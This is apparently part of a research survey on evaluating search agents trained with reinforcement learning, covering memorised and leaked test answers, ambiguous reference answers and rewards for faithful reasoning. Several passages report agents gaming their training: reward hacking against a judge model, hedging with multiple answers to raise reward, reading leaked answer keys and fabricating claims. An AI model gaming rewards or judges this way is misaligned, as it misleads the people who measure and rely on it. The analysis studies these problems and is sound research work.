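The figures include correct answers that come from memorised test questions, known facts and lucky guesses. Guesses matter most for questions that offer two options, such as whether two bands come from the same country, because a model that knows nothing gets about half of them right. Rewording the questions would help separate memorised questions from known facts, because a model that knows a fact should still produce it when the wording changes, but one that has only memorised the benchmark's text may not.

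Questions that both models can answer from memory make the benefit of training look smaller. Suppose a trained agent gets 60 of 100 questions right and the untrained model gets 50, and both can answer the same 30 from memory. Without those 30, the scores are 30 and 20 out of 70, and the gap grows from 10 percentage points to about 14. Memory exaggerates the benefit only if training also improves recall, and the gains from reinforcement learning without search suggest that it sometimes does.

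### SeekBench's two filters

Shao and colleagues tried to remove memorised and ambiguous questions before scoring agents on SeekBench. They dropped a question as contaminated if agents answered it correctly within three tries without searching. They dropped a question as ambiguous or unanswerable if an agent got full credit for a speculative answer while a stronger model, GPT-4.1-mini, declined to answer and gave a good reason.

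The paper's example of an ambiguous question is "Who developed the CPU?" An agent that answers "John von Neumann" gets full credit. GPT-4.1-mini replied that it didn't know, because the information mentioned von Neumann, J. Presper Eckert and others without identifying a single developer. GPT-4.1-mini's response is better, and removing the question prevents agents from getting credit for a guess.

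SeekBench's F1 scores, from 33.5 for the untrained model to 39.8 for ASearcher, cover only the questions that remained after filtering. Shao and colleagues don't report the same systems' scores on the unfiltered questions, so readers can't tell how filtering changed the gaps between them. They also don't report how many questions each filter removed. Their 28,493 traces average about 4,750 for each of the six systems, while the seven test sets contain more than 50,000 questions. If each system attempted each question once, either the filters removed most of the questions or the researchers used a sample.

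Both filters select questions by whether an agent succeeded, which can distort a comparison of success rates. Suppose the untrained model gets 40 of 100 questions right, and the trained agent gets the same 40 and ten more. If a filter removes those ten, each system gets 40 of 90 right and the gap disappears, whether the trained agent guessed the ten answers or worked them out.

Most of this risk comes from the ambiguity filter. GPT-4.1-mini's reply about the CPU refers to the information it had, so it was apparently answering from retrieved passages, but Shao and colleagues don't specify which ones. Suppose that on a multi-hop question it was given only the passages from a first search, while the trained agent found the missing fact with a second. GPT-4.1-mini would be right to decline, but the filter could then remove a question that the agent was right to answer and that showed its skill.

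The filter may also remove more of the trained agents' successes than the untrained model's. In the CPU example, full credit depends on an exact match, and reinforcement learning trains agents to write the short answers this requires. An untrained model that wrote "The CPU was developed by John von Neumann" would be guessing just as much, but it wouldn't get full credit, so it wouldn't trigger the filter.

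Another problem is that the filter removes ambiguous questions only when an agent happens to match the reference answer. Suppose 20 of 100 questions are ambiguous, and an agent gets 48 of the 80 clear ones right (60%). It also matches the reference on ten of the ambiguous ones, for a total of 58 out of 100. If GPT-4.1-mini declines to answer all 20, the filter removes the ten matches and keeps the ten misses. The agent's score falls to 48 out of 90 (53%), which is further from its 60% on clear questions than the unfiltered 58% was. A fair filter would remove ambiguous questions regardless of how the agents answered.

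The filter can also miss faulty questions. The question about the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5 apparently stayed in the evaluation. The ReSearch agent answered it with the winner of a series on another channel.

The memory filter is easier to defend, because it removes questions that were answered correctly without searching, while the scores measure success with searching. If every system had to answer without a search engine, and the filter removed every question that any of them got right, the remaining questions would be a reasonable test of searching. But the description doesn't show whether the agents had to answer from memory or chose to. If they had a choice, the filter would mostly remove questions answered by systems that often skip searching. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the untrained model searched about half as often as Search-R1, so the filter may have removed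 more of the untrained model's successes. That would be the opposite of the ambiguity filter's likely bias.

The word "contaminated" is also too strong for the removed questions. Shao and colleagues infer that a question answered without searching was probably in the pretraining data, but a model can correctly name the winner of an election without having been trained on the test question. The number of questions removed also depends on the scoring. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a filter based on three tries without searching would remove 17% of Natural Questions if answers were scored by exact match and 42% if they were scored by the judge.

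### Scores on unfiltered questions

The gap between Search-R1 and the untrained model is much smaller on SeekBench than in Jin and colleagues' experiments. The unfiltered scores in *A2SEARCH* suggest a simpler explanation than the filtering of test questions. The table gives averages over the seven test sets, calculated from the published scores for 7-billion-parameter models.

| Method | Exact match | Judge model |
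|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no search | 19.0% | 29.8% |
| Untrained, one search with the question | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Untrained, repeated searching by prompting (IRCoT) | 28.2% | 52.4% |
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| ReSearch | 43.9% | 58.3% |

Even without filtering, Search-R1's lead over IRCoT falls from 15.1 points by exact match to 3.1 by the judge. That 3.1-point lead is smaller than Search-R1's lead over the untrained model on SeekBench, where F1 gives partial credit. A more forgiving measure is therefore enough to produce gaps as small as SeekBench's. The filters may still have had an effect, since the two experiments differ in their prompts and measures.

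The same scores weaken some earlier evidence for ReSearch. Chen and colleagues used a judge to score answers on three multi-hop sets that ReSearch hadn't trained on, and found it 11 to 22 points ahead of Iter-RetGen. Zhang and colleagues also reported judge scores on those sets. IRCoT was the stronger of their two prompted methods, and ReSearch led it by only 2.4 points on HotpotQA, 8.0 on Bamboogle and 11.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Even allowing for a judge's leniency towards long answers, ReSearch's lead over the best untrained method is clearly smaller than its lead over Iter-RetGen.

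### Questions with more than one supported answer

One MuSiQue question asks who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love". The performer, Rodney Crowell, has released music on several labels. The reference answer is Warner Music Group, which owns one of them, but Sony Music Entertainment owns another, Columbia. An agent that finds Crowell, then his Columbia recordings, then Sony scores zero, even though it has done everything the question asks.

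Researchers knew about such questions before search agents existed. *AmbigQA*, a 2020 benchmark, consists of questions from Natural Questions for which people wrote the alternative answers. Its test questions have 2.1 answers on average. Annotating questions by hand is expensive, and this work covered mainly single-hop questions.

Zhang and colleagues automated the search for alternative answers. They took 49,938 training questions from MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Natural Questions, and had five trained agents (versions of Search-R1 and ReSearch) attempt each question 16 times. This produced almost four million traces, which they then narrowed down in three steps.

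1. They removed answers that meant the same as the reference, along with duplicates. If an agent never gave the reference answer to a question in 16 attempts, they discarded all its attempts at that question, on the grounds that it probably couldn't solve it.
2. Four language models checked whether the retrieved passages supported each remaining answer. An answer passed if at least three of the four found full support.
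3. Another model grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "five" and "5".

They found at least one supported alternative for 19.0% of the questions. They later applied a similar procedure to the test sets, with six attempts per agent. They also trained an agent to list several answers, and the last column of the table shows how often it did.

| Dataset | Training questions with an alternative | Test questions with an alternative | Test questions to which the multi-answer agent gave several answers |
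|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 27.6% | 19.7% | 47.1% |
| PopQA | – | 14.7% | 25.0% |
| Natural Questions | 19.3% | 12.7% | 25.8% |
| HotpotQA | – | 11.1% | 27.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 7.2% | 8.6% | 21.2% |
| Bamboogle | – | 8.0% | 13.6% |
| TriviaQA | – | 7.0% | 15.4% |

Most of the alternatives seem to be genuine. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the accepted answers and agreed with 96. Some alternatives, though, reflect a difference in precision more than ambiguity. One 2WikiMultiHopQA question asks where the husband of Hayranidil Kadın died. The reference answer is Constantinople, and the alternative is Çırağan Palace, which is in that city. A person marking the test would probably accept either answer without calling the question ambiguous.

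The percentages are probably too low for other reasons. When the researchers accepted answers with only two votes, their agreement fell to 79%, but the number of accepted traces rose from 19,529 to 36,096. If those figures are taken at face value, the stricter rule threw out nearly 10,000 traces with valid answers. The first step also discards an agent's attempts when the agent consistently answers a different reading of the question from the annotator's, and a single reference answer does the most harm on those questions.

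*AmbigQA* also indicates that human annotators find alternative answers to many more questions than the automated method does. Its questions have 2.1 answers on average, or 1.1 beyond the first. If only 12.7% of Natural Questions had alternative answers, each of those questions would need almost nine extra answers to produce that average.

### What a single reference answer does to the scores

If an agent sometimes picks a reading that the benchmark doesn't list, its score understates how often it finds a defensible answer. Let T be the share of questions for which it finds one, a the share of questions that are ambiguous, and h how often it picks the reference reading when a question is ambiguous. If T is the same for clear and ambiguous questions, then

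score = T × [1 − a(1 − h)].

The judge model marks 30.0% of Search-R1's MuSiQue answers as correct. With a = 19.7% and h = 0.5, the formula gives T = 33.3%, so ambiguity would be lowering the agent's score by about three points. On TriviaQA, where only 7.0% of questions have a known alternative, the score would rise from 77.1% to 79.9%. These corrections are modest, but they would be larger if the true share of ambiguous questions is much higher.

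If the trained and untrained models choose between readings of an ambiguous question in the same way, ambiguity lowers both scores by the same proportion and slightly narrows the gap between them. But the reward may change how a model chooses. An outcome reward based on one reference answer is zero for both a wrong answer and a supported alternative, so training should favour the readings that annotators usually had in mind.

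Suppose a test has 80 clear questions and 20 ambiguous ones, and two models, one trained with reinforcement learning and one not, each find a defensible answer to half of each kind. Both score 40 on the clear questions. Of the 10 ambiguous questions that each answers defensibly, the untrained model picks the interpretation used in the answer key for 5, while the trained model has learned to pick it for 8. The trained model therefore scores 48 and the untrained one 45, even though the trained model doesn't search or reason any better.

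This is an inference, and no experiment in *A2SEARCH* isolates the effect. The most relevant comparison is between Search-R1 and a control agent that Zhang and colleagues trained with the original single references. Unlike Search-R1, the control had trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. It scored 16.5 points higher than Search-R1 on that test set, but only 7.2 points higher on Bamboogle and 1.9 on TriviaQA, which neither agent had trained on. Training on a benchmark's own kind of question evidently brings a benefit that doesn't fully carry over to other sets. Since a judge scored the answers, their wording can't explain much of it.

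Part of that benefit could come from learning which reading of an ambiguous question the reference answer follows. Another 2WikiMultiHopQA question asks which country a prince's mother came from. The reference answer is Germany, although she was a princess of Württemberg, which only later became part of Germany. An agent trained on thousands of questions from the same templates could learn to name the modern country. It could also learn how to break such questions into searches, which would be a real but narrow skill. To separate the two effects, researchers would need ambiguous questions with all their answers listed, so that they could measure how often a model picks the reference reading before and after training.

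### Giving credit for several answers

Zhang and colleagues propose letting agents give more than one answer. Their score, AnsF1, works like ordinary F1 but counts whole answers instead of words. Precision is the share of the agent's answers that match a listed answer, and recall is the share of the listed answers that the agent gives. If the listed answers are Warner and Sony, an agent that gives only Warner has precision 1, recall 0.5 and AnsF1 0.67, and an agent that gives both scores 1 on all three.

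Their training reward is 0 for a badly formatted trace and 0.1 for a well-formatted one with no matching answer. If at least one answer matches, it is

reward = 1 − 0.4 × (1 − AnsF1).

So naming one of the two owners earns 0.87. The factor 0.4 controls the penalty for an unnecessary answer. With 0.2, the agent learned to list more and more answers, and with 0.8 it nearly always gave only one.

The weakness of this reward is that it treats an agent's doubt like ambiguity in the question. Suppose a question has one listed answer, and the agent has narrowed it down to two equally likely names. If it gives one name, its average reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. If it gives both, its reward is always 0.87. Giving both names produces a higher average reward unless the agent is more than about 85% sure of one of them. The reward therefore encourages the agent to hedge when the evidence supports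 a single answer and the agent should search again.

The multi-answer agent does seem to hedge sometimes. On every test set, it gave several answers 1.7 to 2.5 times as often as the automated method found an alternative answer. Part of that excess may be real ambiguity, which the method probably underestimates.

This makes the agent's better scores hard to interpret. At 7 billion parameters, its average judge score on the four multi-hop sets was 62.7, compared with 57.5 for the control agent, which was trained on the same questions with single references. But AnsF1 also favours hedging, since an answer that gives two names, one of them right, scores 0.67, while choosing one of the two at random scores 0.5 on average. On *AmbigQA*, where human annotators listed the alternatives, the multi-answer agent scored 56.6 and the control 52.4. That supports the claim that the multi-answer agent finds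 more of the valid answers, though hedging can raise scores on *AmbigQA* too.

### Answer keys on the live web

Agents that search the live web can also find the test itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types of leak by how much the search exposes.

| Type of leak | What the search returns | How the researchers detect it |
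|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A link to a site that hosts or names the benchmark | A program compares the web address with a list of patterns |
| Question context | A page with the question's wording or source, but no answer | A program finds the longest piece of text shared with the question, relative to the question's length |
| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and its answer | A language model checks for long verbatim extracts from the question next to the right answer |

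The detector for explicit answers is fairly accurate. On 160 questions that people had labelled, it found 83% of the leaks and had no false positives. On another set, people confirmed 95% of the cases it flagged. The address patterns are much cruder. They include the bare words "test" and "question", so a page about a blood test could count as a leak.

Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments with Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent, on six sets of medical questions. The table shows the share of questions with a leaked answer, calculated by adding up their published counts.

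| Test set | Questions | With a leaked answer | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

Finding a leaked answer greatly improves the agent's accuracy. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time on the turn when it found a leaked answer and 79% of the time one turn later. The 19% is artificially low because a turn with no stated answer counts as wrong. The other two types of leak had no consistent effect. On MedMCQA, the agent did worse than average on questions where it found the question's context but no answer.

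Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. That figure seems to come from HLE-149, a set of very hard biology and chemistry questions, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions without any flagged address. The difference is weak evidence of inflation. Only three of the 149 questions had a leaked answer, so the leaks could have raised the score by at most about two points. The rest of the difference comes from comparing different questions, and with only about 75 questions in each group, it could easily be due to chance.

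MedMCQA gives a better estimate because leaks are common in it. The agent got about 95% of the questions with a leaked answer right and about 85% of the others. The leaks raised its score by about 2.5 points if it would otherwise have got 85% of the leaked questions right, and by about 5.4 points if it would have got only 72.5% right, its overall accuracy without search. Searching added almost 15 points on this set, so leaks probably explain some of the benefit but not most.

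A search agent can often find leaked test answers without scoring much higher. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, visited a page containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can have added very little to its score. Its traces are still poor evidence of reasoning, because an agent that has read the answer doesn't need to work it out.

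Restricting an agent to reputable sources doesn't always keep it from finding leaked answers. Valyu, which searches curated collections, found none for MedQA but found them for most of a sample from PubMedQA, whose questions come from medical articles in a database that Valyu searches. (The paper gives the share as both 78% and 65%.) Whether this counts as a leak depends on what the test is for. PubMedQA is meant to test whether a model can interpret a study's results, so finding the study's own conclusion defeats the purpose. In Search-R1's tests, the questions also come from the collection that the agent searches, but there the agent is supposed to find the source.

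Search-R1 can retrieve published test answers when it uses a live search engine. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, its score on SimpleQA more than doubled when it searched Google instead of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. SimpleQA's questions and answers are public, so some of that rise could come from pages that reproduce them. Most of it probably comes from Google's wider coverage, but only a check of the retrieved pages would show how much each contributed.

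*Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild* proposes replacing fixed question sets with questions generated from explicit evidence, so that each round of testing can use new ones. New questions can't have appeared in a model's training data or in an online answer key. But the model may still have memorised the facts needed to answer them, so researchers would also need to test it without a search engine to see how much searching contributes.

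## Whether rewarding the reasoning improves both reasoning and accuracy

Better test questions measure more fairly what an agent has learned, but they can't show what it would have learned under a different reward. To test the effect of the reward, several groups have trained two versions of an agent, one rewarded only for correct answers and one also rewarded for the steps it takes to reach them.

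If the added reward improves the reasoning but not accuracy, the outcome reward had not developed that reasoning, and the test questions can be answered largely without it. If accuracy also rises, better reasoning probably helps the agent answer, and the outcome reward alone had not produced it. If neither changes, either the agent already had the reasoning skill or the added reward doesn't teach it.

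### A small reward for faithful thoughts

VERITAS, the training method in *Beyond Correctness*, turns two of the paper's faithfulness measures into rewards. The total for a trace is

R = EM + 0.05E + 0.02A,

where E scores whether the thoughts after each search use the results, and A is 1 if the last thought contains the final answer. The paper leaves out the link from thought to query because existing agents already do well on it. The paper's smaller judge model, fine-tuned on 24,000 of Claude's judgments, supplies E.

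A right answer earns 1.07 with fully faithful thoughts and 1.00 without them, while a wrong answer earns at most 0.07, so the reward depends mostly on correctness. The faithfulness weights stay small because VERITAS uses PPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which would magnify these weights in any group where every answer is right.

VERITAS trains on exact match alone for the first pass through the questions, then gradually raises the faithfulness weights over the next half pass. The table shows averages over the seven test sets for 7-billion-parameter agents.

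| Reward | Exact match | Evidence to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| With E, phased in | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| With E and A, phased in | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.870 |
| With E from the start | 0.433 | 0.766 | Not reported |

The agent with the phased-in reward for E beat the exact-match agent on all seven datasets, so the gain in accuracy is probably real, but it is small. Three further training runs scored 0.442, 0.446 and 0.445, which suggest a gain closer to 1.3 points than 1.6. The agent trained with a format reward scored 0.436, even though its thoughts are far less faithful.

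Accuracy and faithfulness also improved mainly on different test sets. On Natural Questions, the evidence-to-thought score rose from 0.762 to 0.933, while exact match barely changed (0.482 to 0.486). On 2WikiMultiHopQA, faithfulness barely changed (0.349 to 0.354), but exact match rose from 0.381 to 0.423. The format-reward agent achieved most of that gain, with an exact match of 0.413, although its faithfulness score was 0.190. If more faithful thoughts were producing the extra right answers, the two scores should rise together on each test set.

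Faithfulness rose most when the reward for E applied from the start, but accuracy ended up about the same as with the exact-match reward alone. *Beyond Correctness* attributes this to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the designers wanted. On this account, the early reward kept the agent from exploring different ways to search, and it concentrated on getting high scores from the judge. The evidence is that the agent's output became less varied and stayed closer to the original model's.

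That evidence shows that the agent explored less, but not that its thoughts lacked substance. The agent may have used its search results more faithfully without gaining accuracy because the questions can be answered without doing so. The accuracy difference may also be too small to need much explanation. The two schedules differ by 1.4 points of exact match, and more than half of that comes from Bamboogle, where they differ by seven questions out of 125. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the agent rewarded from the start was much more faithful (0.595 against 0.354) and slightly more accurate.

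### No credit for unsupported claims

Chen, Zhang and Cai put far more weight on support in MedAgent-R1, their medical agent. They had found that outcome-only training roughly doubled its rate of fabricated claims. Their reward for a trace is

R = CG + 0.2V + 0.5F − 0.1N.

C is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. F measures how well the search results support the evidence summary. An entailment model scores each claim in the summary against the search results that the claim cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, F is the average score; otherwise it is −0.5. G, the gate, is 1 when F is positive and 0 otherwise, so a right answer earns no credit for correctness if any claim lacks support. V is the share of searches that return relevant results, and N is the number of searches divided by eight, capped at 1.

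The next table works out the reward for four invented traces. All searches return relevant results, and supported claims score 0.9.

| Trace | Searches | Gate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, every claim supported | 3 | Open | 1.61 |
| Wrong answer, every claim supported | 3 | Open | 0.61 |
| Right answer, one unsupported claim | 3 | Closed | −0.09 |
| Right answer from memory | 0 | Closed | −0.25 |

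A well-supported wrong answer earns more than a right answer with one unsupported claim, the reverse of what an outcome reward does.

The other terms make it harder to cheat through the searches. An agent that doesn't search has nothing to cite, so F is −0.5 and the gate stays closed. An agent could search many times and attach many citations to every claim in the hope that one fits, but N slightly penalizes this. V discourages vague queries. Removing each part in turn shows how much it contributes.

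| Reward | Accuracy | Fabrication rate | Evidence completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |
| Without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% | 74.2 |
| Without V | 73.4% | 6.5% | 79.8 |
| Without N | 74.9% | 5.8% | 81.5 |

The full reward cut fabrication by 27 points but changed accuracy by only half a point, which is about the variation between training runs. Results for the 14-billion-parameter agent were similar: fabrication fell from 30.5% to 4.3%, while accuracy went from 77.8% to 78.4%. This is the clearest case of an outcome reward failing to develop a skill that the questions don't require.

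Learning to attach citations must explain some of the fall in fabrication, since uncited claims count as fabricated. But the agent didn't just make fewer claims, because then it would have covered less of what the physicians thought a good summary should contain.

Chen, Zhang and Cai call the gate necessary, and it accounts for the last eight points of the fall in fabrication. The continuous reward for support seems to matter more than the gate for completeness. Completeness was 65.3 with the gate and a weight on F of 0.1, lower than with a weight of 0.5 and no gate. Raising the weight to 1.0 increased completeness to 86.2, but the agent began to hedge and accuracy fell to 74.1%.

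For the patient with diabetes and an earlier heart attack, the outcome-trained agent had searched once and misquoted a drug trial from memory. The gate-trained agent gave the same recommendation but searched three times, found the trial report, and then correctly gave 38% as the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. In the test on patient consultations, the gate-trained agent scored 64.5 out of 100 for safety and the outcome-trained agent scored 51.3, although the reward contains no term for safety.

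The test in which the researchers swapped or removed the search results suggests that the two agents reach the same accuracy by different routes.

| Search results | Outcome-only reward | Full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| From unrelated questions | 69.4% | 58.5% |
| None | 67.8% | 54.6% |

Without search results, the gated agent scores 13 points lower than the outcome-trained one, and also lower than the model both started from (57.9%). Everything it gained in training depends on having results to read. Some of the drop could come from the agent not giving answers it could have got right, because its prompt tells it to state when the evidence is insufficient. Either way, its reliance on search results doesn't make it more accurate on these questions, but it matters to a clinician who needs to check the answer against a source.

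### Rewards for useful searches

Other researchers reward what a search contributes, partly because GRPO learns nothing from an outcome reward when every attempt at a question fails. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *IG-Search* that every attempt failed for 58% of questions at the start of training and 10% at the end.

Their remedy scores each query by its information gain, which is how much the results raise the model's confidence in the correct answer:

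IG = log P(answer | actual results) − average log P(answer | random results).

The random results come from searches for other questions, and the probabilities are averages per token of the answer. In one example, the agent has to name the director of the film that won the Academy Award for Best Picture for 1994. One attempt searches for that year's winner and finds a passage saying that Robert Zemeckis directed *Forrest Gump*, but answers with the name of a producer. Another searches for "best picture movies" and finds only general facts about the award. Both attempts earn zero for their answers, but the first query has an information gain of 1.58 and the second has a gain of 0.08. A gain of 1.58 means that the results made each token of the right answer about five times as probable, on average. The method adds a bonus only to the advantage of the query's tokens.

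The bonus needed several safeguards. When poor queries received the full penalty, the agent learned to avoid searching, and average exact match fell from 0.430 to 0.391. When the bonus was not divided by query length, the agent wrote needlessly long queries that increased its bonus. The method also ignores gains between −0.5 and 0.5, because the score is misleading when the model can already answer correctly. For example, a sensible query about when the Eiffel Tower was completed scored −0.24 because the passage mentioned 1887 as well as 1889, which slightly lowered the model's confidence in the right year.

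With the bonus, the 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 0.430, compared with 0.403 without it. Even without the bonus, the reward covers whether the agent's notes on the search results contain the answer, so the baseline isn't outcome-only. Search-R1, which uses an outcome-only reward, averaged 0.312. That is 11.8 points below the agent with the bonus, but the two agents also differ in their format and in the note-taking step. A format reward alone had lifted Jin and colleagues' smallest agent by almost nine points, so most of the 11.8-point gap can't be attributed to the bonus.

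Its effect on searching is easier to interpret. The agent learned to stop after one search when one was enough. On single-hop sets it made 1.3 searches per question, compared with 2.0 for AutoRefine, the method it builds on. On multi-hop sets the two made about the same number, 2.4 and 2.3.

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) provide the best-controlled comparison in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*. They built 14,000 training questions, each with a record of every fact needed for the answer and the passages that state those facts. They then trained Qwen3-4B on these questions under different rewards, holding everything else constant. The outcome reward was F1, and the added reward was coverage, the share of the necessary facts that the agent had retrieved.

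One question asks which dynasty the father of Burma's king from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. The agent needs the king's name, his father's name and the father's dynasty. A search that finds the king's name and the dynasty, but not the father's name, has a coverage of 2/3. Under a stricter version of the measure, the dynasty counts only once the agent has also found the father's name, so the same search scores 1/3.

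| Added reward | Bonus for the whole trace | Credit for the query that found the fact |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcome only) | 51.25 | 51.25 |
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage in logical order | 52.82 | 52.96 |

The best version raised F1 by 3.09 points on average and by 4.81 on multi-hop questions. Crediting the individual query worked better than raising the reward for the whole trace, as we would expect if the difficulty is learning which step helped. Requiring logical order brought no clear benefit. These differences are approximate because each test set had at most 512 questions and the researchers had consulted the test sets while developing the method.

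Huang and colleagues also compared the agents when they had found the same share of the evidence, and the agents answered about equally well. The added reward had taught the agent to find more evidence, but there was no clear sign that the agent used that evidence better.

### A reward for being influenced by the evidence

CIPO, the method Guo and colleagues propose, aims to improve the agent's use of evidence. It uses their masking score as a reward, which is calculated by hiding the search results to measure how much they influenced the agent's next thought and query. CIPO standardises the masking scores and final-answer rewards separately within each group of attempts, then credits each turn with its own score plus those of all later turns.

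| Reward, 7B agent | F1 | Uses supporting evidence | Uses irrelevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.372 | 21.9% | 11.3% |
| Masking score only | 0.430 | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| Both | 0.504 | 60.7% | 9.1% |

With the masking score alone, the agent responded more to everything it retrieved, useful or not. Adding the outcome reward brought its use of irrelevant evidence back down. So an outcome reward teaches an agent which evidence to follow, provided something else makes it attend to evidence.

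The table overstates the gain in accuracy. Its first row may not be a separate control, because the scores match those of Search-R1's instruction-tuned version elsewhere in the paper to three decimal places on all seven test sets. Guo and colleagues also report a score of 0.429 for an agent trained with ordinary GRPO on the same questions. The gain over that agent is 7.5 points instead of 13.2. If the first row is Search-R1, its low use of supporting evidence may also reflect other differences in training.

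The better baseline also makes the middle row more surprising. An agent with no reward for correct answers scored 0.430, as high as one rewarded only for correct answers. Some of that could come from learning the mechanics of searching, as small agents do with a format reward. But it also matters which text is hidden. When the researchers kept the usual outcome reward but masked a random stretch of context instead of the search results, the 3-billion-parameter agent scored 0.382, compared with 0.456 for CIPO.

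The next table compares the accuracy gains from rewarding the steps of general search agents, using the closest baseline in each case.

| Study | Added reward | Measure | Gain (points) | What the baseline rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 7B | Influence of results on the next step | F1 | 7.5 | Answers |
| Huang and colleagues, 4B | Necessary facts found | F1 | 3.1 | Answers |
| Liang and colleagues, 3B | Information gain of each query | EM | 2.7 | Answers and notes |
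| *Beyond Correctness*, 7B | Faithful thoughts | EM | 1.6 | Answers |

Rewards for finding or responding to evidence raised accuracy more than the reward for faithful thoughts did, though the models, questions and measures differ too much for a strict ranking. This pattern is plausible because a better query can retrieve a fact the agent was missing, while a better account of the results helps only if the agent would otherwise have misused them.

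### Training agents to look past copied claims

EchoSpec is a harder test of this idea because the right answer depends on finding one primary source among many copies of a false claim. Yang and colleagues train the agent in two stages because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model sometimes produces, and their starting models rarely searched past the copies.

In the first stage, a 32-billion-parameter model solves training questions with a hint that names the chain of articles leading to the source. Without the hint, that model adopts the false claim 63% of the time. The researchers keep a trace only if the model reaches the source and answers correctly or, when they have deleted the source, if it refuses to answer after at least three searches. Each article in the chain must also have appeared in the question or in earlier results before the model searched for it,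 which stops the model from copying the hint. The researchers then remove the hint and train the smaller agent to imitate the traces.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with a penalty for wrong answers and reduced credit for right answers given without the source. It also adds a bonus proportional to

S + 0.5B,

where S is 1 if the agent has retrieved the source and B is the share of intermediate articles it has found. The bonus is the same whether the agent then answers or refuses, so it encourages searching without changing when the agent should answer.

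With eight false copies in the collection, EchoSpec's agents adopted the false answer in 29% to 31% of the cases they had previously answered correctly. The rate was 30 to 44 percentage points higher for the seven published agents built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. EchoSpec's agents found the primary source for 26% to 27% of questions, nearly four times the starting model's rate and about 1.7 times the rate after exact-match training. They did about as well with two search engines not used in their training, adopting the false answer in 25% to 30% of cases.

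The agents improved partly by searching better and partly by learning to refuse, which counts as resisting the false claim. The imitation stage also contributed, so the result doesn't show the effect of the reward alone.

Here too, overall accuracy seems to have changed little despite a large change in how the agents handle evidence. On the standard test sets, 47% to 55% of the answers EchoSpec's agents gave were correct. Counting the questions it refused to answer, the Qwen agent got somewhere between 35% and 41% right, about the same as Search-R1.

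### When the reward is also the measure

A reward for reasoning creates a problem that exact match doesn't have. Researchers need some measure of good reasoning to train the agent, and they often use the same measure, or a close relative, to show that training worked. Let t be the true share of faithful thoughts, s the share of those that a judge passes, and f the share of unfaithful thoughts that it passes by mistake. Then

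measured faithfulness = ts + (1 − t)f.

With t = 0.6, s = 0.95 and f = 0.1, the measured score is 0.61. If the agent learns phrases that fool the judge, so that f rises to 0.32, the score rises to 0.70, an increase the size of the one VERITAS reports, without any change in true faithfulness.

VERITAS is the most exposed to this problem because the model that supplied the reward also scored the trained agents. *Beyond Correctness* defends its evaluation by noting that Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the agents in its first experiments, but those agents were all trained by others. The human check doesn't resolve the problem either, because its 100 examples came from the original Search-R1. The reward model's agreement with Claude ranged from 73% to 97%, depending on the agent and test set, so reliability on one agent's traces doesn't guarantee reliability on another's. The reward model's standard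 is also loose enough to pass a thought that mentions a passage but misreads it.

In a VERITAS result that is harder to dismiss, the agent rewarded only for using its search results also became more likely to state its answer in its last thought, even though the reward didn't cover this. A simple text check measures this, so the agent can't raise the score by learning what the judge favors. The score rose most on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 0.644 to 0.872, but fell on TriviaQA and PopQA.

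The other studies keep the reward and the evaluation further apart.

| Study | Basis of the added reward | Evaluation of evidence use or searching | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zhang and Cai | Entailment model's score for each cited claim | GPT-5.5 applies nearly the same definition of support | Physicians' ratings; swapped search results |
| Guo and colleagues | Effect of hiding the results | GPT-5.5 classifies traces | People checked the evidence passages extracted by a model |
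| Huang and colleagues | Annotated facts found | Annotated facts found, on separate questions | Answers compared at equal coverage |
| Yang and colleagues | Source found; right answer or refusal | Source found; false answers adopted | New questions and search engines |

Liang and colleagues evaluate answers and searches, so their results don't bear on whether the agent reasons better from what it finds.

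MedAgent-R1 has the strongest evidence from human raters. Chen, Zhang and Cai designed the reward to match the fabrication measure, so a large fall in fabrication was expected even with a different judge. But three physicians who didn't know which model had written each response rated the gated agent's use of evidence at 4.32 out of 5, and the outcome-trained agent's at 2.87. In a separate check of 300 cited claims, physicians found 5.2% of the gated agent's claims unsupported, compared with 29.9% of the other agent's. These percentages don't estimate the rates for all claims, because the sample contained extra claims that GPT-5.5 had rejected, but they confirm that the gated agent's claims are better supported.

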